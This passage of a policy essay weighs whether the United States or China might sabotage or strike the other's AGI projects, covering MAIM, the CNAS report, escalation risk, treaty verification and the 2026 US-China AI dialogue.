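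Their stronger reply is that the race would be dangerous even without MAIM. They think a country with weak AI, such as Russia, might choose outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. On this view, limited sabotage could prevent a larger war by giving frightened governments a less extreme option. A fair assessment would therefore compare the risk of war with sabotage to the risk without it.

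Supporters of MAIM also say the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could otherwise spend on research, and it might choose less dangerous methods of development if those were less likely to provoke an attack. They add that MAIM, unlike nuclear retaliation, does not depend on anyone identifying the attacker, because it aims to disrupt projects. An anonymous attack may well disrupt a project, but the victim will look for a culprit and could blame the wrong country.

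In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months later the United States and Israel were fighting a full-scale war with Iran. Whatever the main cause of that war, the comparison no longer supports the view that a state can keep making limited attacks without a wider war following.

RAND researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the danger without threatening preventive attacks. Mazarr proposes mutual restraint and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI industries better able to survive an attack.

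### The CNAS report and the Chinese reaction

The CNAS report of August 2026 brought this debate to a wider public. It advises American officials to rehearse a possible intervention against a Chinese AGI project, hold talks with China about AI, and prepare to copy or steal AGI technology if China develops it first. Its recommendations do not include strikes.

The report discusses attacks as options. Its author, Jacob Stokes, who once worked in the White House, thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He describes missiles and bombs as the last and most dangerous option, with the greatest risk of escalation.

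At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and other agencies should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which might include military strikes on Chinese data centres. This goes further than recommending an exercise, but it is not a call to attack.

Journalists focused mostly on the strikes, as did Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, and critics in the United States. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, warned that attacking Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers. He thought it extremely reckless to attack the sites over what they might be used for in future.

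CNAS's written report contains an argument against strikes that received less attention. CNAS concludes that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other. The country that built it would first have to turn the technology into wealth, military power or influence, and it might fail. If CNAS is right, a government that saw its rival approach AGI would have time to respond in other ways before it had to consider war.

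The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed the ties between CNAS and the American government, and suggested that such ideas might become official policy. It also argued that the global digital order would collapse if governments could label any country's supercomputers or chip plants a strategic threat. The Chinese news site Guancha reported criticism that the proposal was reckless and pushed technological competition towards open war.

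Neither article states Chinese military policy, and state media have reason to make American ideas sound alarming. Still, the reaction shows how hard it would be to present a strike as limited. Global Times took a think tank's discussion of a hypothetical attack as evidence of how far American pressure on Chinese technology might go. After a real attack, officials in Beijing would probably be at least as suspicious.

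### Limited conflicts between nuclear powers

The main evidence that a limited attack can stay limited is that nuclear powers have fought each other, and have been attacked at home, without a nuclear war resulting.

| Conflict | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Soldiers fought over a disputed river island, and Moscow hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites | The two prime ministers met in September, and border talks began in October |
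| India and Pakistan at Kargil, 1999 | Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on India's side of the line dividing Kashmir, and India fought to retake them | Pakistan withdrew after American pressure |
| India and Pakistan, May 2025 | India struck sites in Pakistan, and both sides then attacked each other's air bases | A ceasefire after four days |
| Ukraine and Russia, since 2022 | Ukraine hit oil refineries, bomber bases, warning radars and data centres inside Russia | The war went on, but Russia did not use nuclear weapons |

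Kargil is the case least like an attack on data centres. India and Pakistan fought over mountain positions in a disputed region, and India ordered its air force not to cross the dividing line, so both governments could see where the fighting was supposed to stop. An attack on a rival's largest data centres has no comparable boundary, because it begins deep inside the rival's undisputed territory.

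The 1969 crisis is closer in motive, since the Soviet Union considered destroying China's nuclear sites. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to such an attack. Fearing one, many Chinese leaders left Beijing in October, and the armed forces went on alert. Even the rumour of a denial attack can therefore make a nuclear power prepare for general war. The border fighting stayed limited, but the crisis cannot show how China would have responded to an attack on its nuclear programme, because the Soviet Union never carried one out.

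India's strikes on Pakistan in May 2025 are the best evidence that a nuclear power can absorb attacks on its home territory. India hit radars and air bases, including one near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. This is close to the danger that Talmadge and Acton described, but Pakistan did not use nuclear weapons, which shows that hitting systems near a rival's nuclear forces does not inevitably lead to nuclear war.

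When India struck Pakistan in May 2025, it said at first that it was attacking militant groups and had avoided Pakistani military sites. Pakistan lost nothing essential to its survival, and it could claim that it had shot down Indian aircraft and answered the attack. Even so, the conflict grew in four days from strikes on nine sites to attacks on major air bases. A campaign to hold back a rival's AI might be harder to keep limited, because it might have to last for years and the rival might think the loss vital.

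Russia has absorbed more serious attacks than Pakistan did. In 2024 Ukrainian drones struck radars that watch for nuclear missiles, and in June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia on trucks to damage bombers able to carry nuclear weapons. Neither these attacks nor those on Yandex and Sberbank provoked a nuclear response. This is good evidence that hitting valuable sites in a nuclear power does not automatically lead it to use nuclear weapons.

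Ukraine's strikes on Russia are weaker evidence about general war. Russia had already invaded Ukraine and was using most of its conventional strength there, so it had few ways left to escalate except nuclear use or an attack on Ukraine's allies. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons and could not threaten the survival of the Russian state. A strike by the United States on China, or by China on the United States, would begin with both sides' forces unused.

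Four conflicts without a nuclear war cannot show that the risk was low. If each had a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, the chance of all four ending without one would still be 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. At 20 per cent each, it would be 41 per cent. The four cases show that escalation is not certain, but the risk could still have been higher than most governments would accept.

### Delaney's estimate

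Delaney gives rough probabilities for a case in which the United States leads in AI and China tries to stop it.

| Question | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| Will China expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence? | About 70% |
| If so, will China's sabotage delay American AI by at least six months? | About 60% |
| If both happen, will the United States back down rather than risk a world war? | About 60% |

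Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that China's sabotage takes place, works and makes the United States yield. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that the sabotage works but the United States does not yield. That 17 per cent includes outcomes short of war, since the United States might ignore the threats and carry on in protected data centres, or retaliate in some limited way.

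Delaney expects the American public to care more about avoiding nuclear war than about gaining a decisive advantage, which would favour backing down. But leaders may see yielding as weakness. The three answers also affect one another, because China will be less willing to sabotage American projects if it expects the United States to escalate. The resulting estimate is one analyst's judgement about unprecedented events, and other reasonable estimates could be half or twice as large.

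### How small the chance of war must be

A state deciding whether to attack can compare the harm it expects to avert with the cost of the war it might start. Attacking makes sense only if

a × L × H > w × C

where L is the chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster, H the harm it would do, a the share of that expected harm the attack averts, w the chance that the attack leads to general war, and C the cost of that war.

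Suppose, with invented figures, that the rival's project has a 50 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100. The expected loss is 50, so an attack that reduces it by 30 per cent prevents an expected loss of 15. If a general war would cause a loss of 150, the attack makes sense only if the chance of it starting one is below 15 ÷ 150, or 10 per cent.

The highest acceptable chance of war depends heavily on the other assumptions. The table shows how it changes when the expected loss from AI is held at 50.

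| Cost of general war | Attack averts 10% of the loss | Attack averts 30% | Attack averts 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 150 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 500 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

Somebody who thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone but that most of humanity would survive a nuclear war might choose the first row. Somebody who agrees with Fearon that AI will not overturn nuclear deterrence would choose the last row or reject the attack outright. Much of the disagreement over denial is therefore about how bad each outcome would be, which better intelligence about the rival's data centres would not settle.

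The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja can be included in the same calculation. If the AI race might lead to war even without an attack, only the additional risk counts against attacking. Suppose waiting carries a 5 per cent chance of general war. In the first example, an attack would then make sense if the chance of war after it stayed below 15 per cent. An attack that lowered the risk of a later war would be even easier to justify, but the attacker would need good evidence that war was otherwise likely.

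Delaney's figures imply a 40 per cent chance that the United States refuses to back down after successful sabotage. If one refusal in four led to general war, the chance of war would reach the 10 per cent limit. To stay within that limit, the attacker would have to be confident that at least three refusals in four would end in something short of general war.

Small risks from separate causes also add up. Suppose there is a 3 per cent chance of general war from each of four causes: misreading the attack, damage to nuclear command systems, the loss of military computing, and a deliberate decision to fight. If these are independent, the combined chance is 1 − 0.97^4, or about 11 per cent, which is above the limit. Careful planning might reduce the first three risks, but it would do little about a rival that understood the attack and decided to fight.

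If the attacker had to strike five times to avert the same 30 per cent of the loss, the acceptable chance of war from each strike would fall to about 2 per cent.

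## Turning a delay into lasting restraint

Because the rival can rebuild, the attacker has to strike again each time it rebuilds, use the delay to make itself safer, or get the rival to accept limits.

### Attacking again

Repeated attacks require lasting access to the rival's territory or computer networks. The attacker has to learn what the rival is rebuilding, reach it, and check whether the attack worked. A country that has won a war can send inspectors or soldiers to do this. Even after Iraq's defeat in 1991, keeping it disarmed took inspectors, an embargo and more air strikes. An attacker that has not won must rely on spies, hackers and weapons that can get past air defences the rival has had time to improve. An attacker that could do this inside China or the United States for many years would already have much of a victor's control.

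The risk of war also accumulates. If each year of enforcement by force carried a 3 per cent chance of general war, the chance would be about 14 per cent over five years (1 − 0.97^5) and about 46 per cent over 20 years. A halt might have to last for decades, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

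The targets would meanwhile become harder to find. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 after four years and fewer than 140 after six. Satellites can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but 140 would fit in an ordinary office building. A rival short of chips for experiments would improve its algorithms more slowly, so the decline might be less steep. The computing needed could also drop suddenly, as it did with the transformer, the design behind most current language models, which cut it about sevenfold.

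Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research that matters, and they would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Bombing cannot restrict research or check compliance in these ways. An attacker could try to kill or kidnap the researchers, but the rival would be very unlikely to see that as a limited attack on computing power.

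### Using the time

A state worried about loss of control could spend the delay learning how to build AI that people can control. To benefit, it would have to finish before the rival recovered, and the rival would have to adopt the results, so the attacker might need to share its best safety methods with the country it had bombed. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially but might still be too short.

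AI systems could perhaps do the safety research faster. According to the MIRI draft, however, the early systems may not be able to solve the hardest problems, and developers may not be able to trust systems that can. The attacker would also have to keep developing advanced AI to get such help, and its own project could then get out of control.

Better defences would help against some dangers. A state that feared domination could protect its missile submarines and repair flaws in its software. Defending against an uncontrolled superintelligence would be much harder, because nobody knows what it would do. Scher and colleagues also warn that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, may stay much cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, attackers may be able to do great damage first.

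The attacker could instead use the time to advance its own AI. For a country that is behind, catching up might remove the fear that led it to attack. But its rival would have lost its data centres so that the attacker could continue the same work, so it would have strong reasons to rebuild in secret or sabotage the attacker in return. A promise to use the lead fairly would not help much, because the attacker could break it later (the commitment problem).

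Barnett and Scher rated the dangers of several possible futures, including an American race for sole control of AI.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States races for sole control | High | Low | High | High |
| States hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Governments barely intervene | High | High | Medium | Medium |
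| Countries agree on a halt and verify it | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are judgements, and Barnett and Scher favour a halt, so its top score is unsurprising. Still, the table shows why stopping a rival while continuing to race may be a poor use of a delay. The risk of war remains high, and the risk of losing control is as high as when governments barely intervene.

A rival might accept being stopped while the other side continued if it depended on that side for protection or received enough in return. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 in exchange for relief from sanctions. Neither China nor the United States depends on the other for protection, and each would want a great deal in return for giving up what it may regard as the most important technology of the century.

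### Limits on one side or on both

Using threats to make a rival stop an AI project is compellence. By Schaub's formula, the threatened harm must exceed the gap between what the rival expects to gain from defiance and what complying is worth to it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival believes it has a 40 per cent chance of gaining something worth 100 if it keeps racing. Its expected gain is 40.

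| What the rival must accept | Value of complying | Cost the threat must impose |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on itself alone | 10 | More than 30 |
| Equal limits on both sides | 35 | More than 5 |
| Equal limits, plus trade and access to safe AI | 45 | None |

Equal limits are worth more to the rival because, although it gives up the hope of winning the race, it no longer has to fear losing. Imposing a loss of 30 on a nuclear power might take near-victory in war, while sanctions or a refusal to sell chips might be enough to impose a loss of 5. A state that accepts limits on itself may therefore need a much smaller military advantage, or none.

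But reciprocity makes agreement harder for the leading country. Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up the American lead in AI. A government that expects to win the race will agree to this only if it thinks winning is also dangerous. Equal limits offer nothing to a state that wants supremacy, though they suit one that fears losing control of AI or being dominated by a rival.

Limits that look equal can also have unequal effects. If a treaty bans larger training runs but lets countries keep their existing models, the country with better models and more chips stays ahead. Washington might therefore accept the treaty more readily than Beijing. An attack before the talks would make the problem worse, because equal limits would preserve the damage. The victim would probably insist on rebuilding first or demand that the attacker shut down some of its own data centres.

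### How a treaty would bind a major power

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban is strict enough that it would have covered DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that surprised American officials in 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations.

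Any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, would have to be kept at a monitored site where inspectors had continuing physical access. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10^15 useful operations a second, they would take about two years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations. To find hidden chips, governments would combine sales records, electricity use, surprise inspections and their own spying. The draft would allow the United States and China to check each other independently, since neither would trust a report from an international body alone.

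Inspections can reveal secret violations, but stopping an open one takes other measures. The draft treaty starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then lets countries use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence, which could include cyberattacks and presumably air strikes. The coalition could use such measures against a small country that refused to join. If China or the United States broke the treaty, only the other would be strong enough to stop it by force, and doing so would carry the same risk of war as it would without a treaty.

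The treaty would still help the enforcing state, which would know much more about the violation and could more easily convince other countries that its response was justified. The violator would also know in advance what act would provoke a response, which MAIM does not yet make clear.

A country that openly left the treaty would still have its chips, because the draft allows data centres to run existing models. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the country might then build superintelligence before others could react. Dismantling the chips and the plants that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but it would also deprive everyone of safe uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections and on governments being willing to act.

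An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), borrows principles from the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Serious violations of those treaties can go to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto, so the treaties offer little help in forcing either country to comply.

The superpowers have usually enforced their treaties with a simpler threat, to stop complying themselves. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, either side could leave with six months' notice. In 1983 American satellites found that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that the treaty did not allow. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and later dismantled the radar, without an American attack. The case is good evidence that a major power can return to compliance under diplomatic pressure. But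 the admission alone took six years, and a forbidden training run could finish in months. A threat to leave also works only if the violator would rather keep the treaty than return to the race.

### Strategies without threats of attack

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his account, the superpowers avoided war with each other during the Cold War because neither could disarm the other, so neither gained from attacking first. MAIM instead bases peace on a constant threat to attack first. It may also fail against the most dangerous rival, since a country that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack.

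Mazarr's alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would show restraint in using new AI capabilities against others.
- The United States would collect much better intelligence on foreign AI, including signs of misuse and loss of control.
- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
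- It would protect its AI industry by hiding, dispersing and fortifying sites, and prepare the whole country for cyberattacks and other disasters.

The strategy depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is right, a country that falls behind in one field has time to respond, and the more urgent dangers are AI systems that escape control or terrorists with AI-designed pathogens. Most reports he has seen suggest that Chinese experts also regard the competition as gradual and do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. He accepts that both governments might become more willing to attack if one clear threshold appeared.

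Mazarr's strategy conflicts with the MIRI draft over where to put the chips. Dispersed and hidden data centres can survive an attack, but inspectors cannot easily count hidden chips. A country that follows Mazarr's advice for several years may therefore make a later treaty harder to verify. It could avoid part of this problem by fortifying known sites instead of concealing new ones.

Frelinger and Mueller also draw on the Cold War. Their Rideout strategy would make the American AI industry better able to survive an attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. The United States would try to avoid disaster whatever course AI took and keep as many choices as possible for later leaders, rather than try to win the race or slow it. This could reduce the fear of domination and so the temptation to attack. It would do less about loss of control, because it does not change the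 pace of development.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) uses game theory to examine when the two countries might cooperate. He starts with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but both countries choose sabotage.

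Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Repetition often encourages cooperation in other games because players can punish cheating later, but a country that expected a decisive lead might not fear later rounds. Finally, he adds dangers to both countries, including misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to others. These can create conditions for cooperation.

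Suppose each country that races and sabotages also makes a disaster more likely, which adds an expected loss of 1.5 for both countries. The figures here are invented for illustration and are not Root's.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Its payoff without the shared danger | Its payoff with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Sabotage | Cooperate | 4 | 2.5 |
| Cooperate | Sabotage | 0 | −1.5 |
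| Sabotage | Sabotage | 2 | −1 |

Without the shared danger, sabotage is the better choice whatever the rival does. With it, cooperation is better if the rival cooperates (3 against 2.5), but sabotage is still better if the rival chooses sabotage (−1 against −1.5). Shared danger therefore makes cooperation possible but not certain. Each country has to believe that the other will cooperate, so inspections might matter more than threats. Both also have to believe in the danger, because a government that thinks the risk is exaggerated still sees its payoffs as those in the third column.

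### Whether restraint needs a threat

A promise not to attack may fail when it matters most, because a government that believed its rival was weeks from a decisive advantage would have a strong reason to break it. If the rival knew its data centres were safe, it would also have less reason to slow down. Mazarr himself says there is too little trust between the two countries for promises to solve the problem, and regards them as a basis for further measures.

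Restraint by one country also fails if others keep going. The MIRI draft estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries stopped but did nothing about the rest of the world, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So even countries that wanted to stop would need a way to press others to join.

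A government can back an agreement by threatening to impose sanctions, withhold chips or resume its own AI development, rather than to attack a data centre. Mazarr also wants to keep the ability to retaliate by many means against anyone who attacks first. These threats carry less risk of immediate war, though they may work too slowly against a project that is nearly finished. States could keep the ability to sabotage in reserve for that case without making it their main policy. Barnett and Scher leave open how countries could move from threatening sabotage to a verified agreement, and suggest studying credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share AI's benefits.

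Domestic politics may be a greater obstacle than the lack of a threat, because a government that does not limit its own companies has little to offer a rival in exchange for limits. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, calls for a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control. He compares the present to the years around 1960, when the superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba before they agreed to limit their weapons. In June he saw little sign of a similar agreement on AI. The American government had chosen not to regulate AI companies, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had a budget of only $10 million.

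### US-China talks in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The first two summits produced bodies for trade and investment, and agreements to improve communication about AI risks (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). In September, American and Chinese officials held a dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations for the first time (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

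In its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be one likely reason to use it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought the September results might be close to the most that US-China relations allowed.

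The channel could help prevent a mistaken war if one country's AI accidentally caused damage in the other. It would do less to resolve suspicions of covert sabotage, because a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He has named uncontrolled AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible subjects for the talks, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both countries have reason to fear these threats, so discussing them fits Root's idea of cooperation based on shared dangers better than limiting either country's best models would.

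In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump rejected global rules that might constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military operation (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would bind both sides equally, but it concerns how armed forces use AI, not how powerful AI becomes. By 28 November, neither government had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

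Taiwan's United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next AI dialogue for 27 November. None of the agreements announced by then limits training runs, chips or research.

The United States has meanwhile kept imposing limits on China alone. On 16 November it restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, partly closing a gap in its earlier export controls. China threatened countermeasures, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Each country can hurt the other by withholding supplies, which might one day help enforce a reciprocal agreement. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
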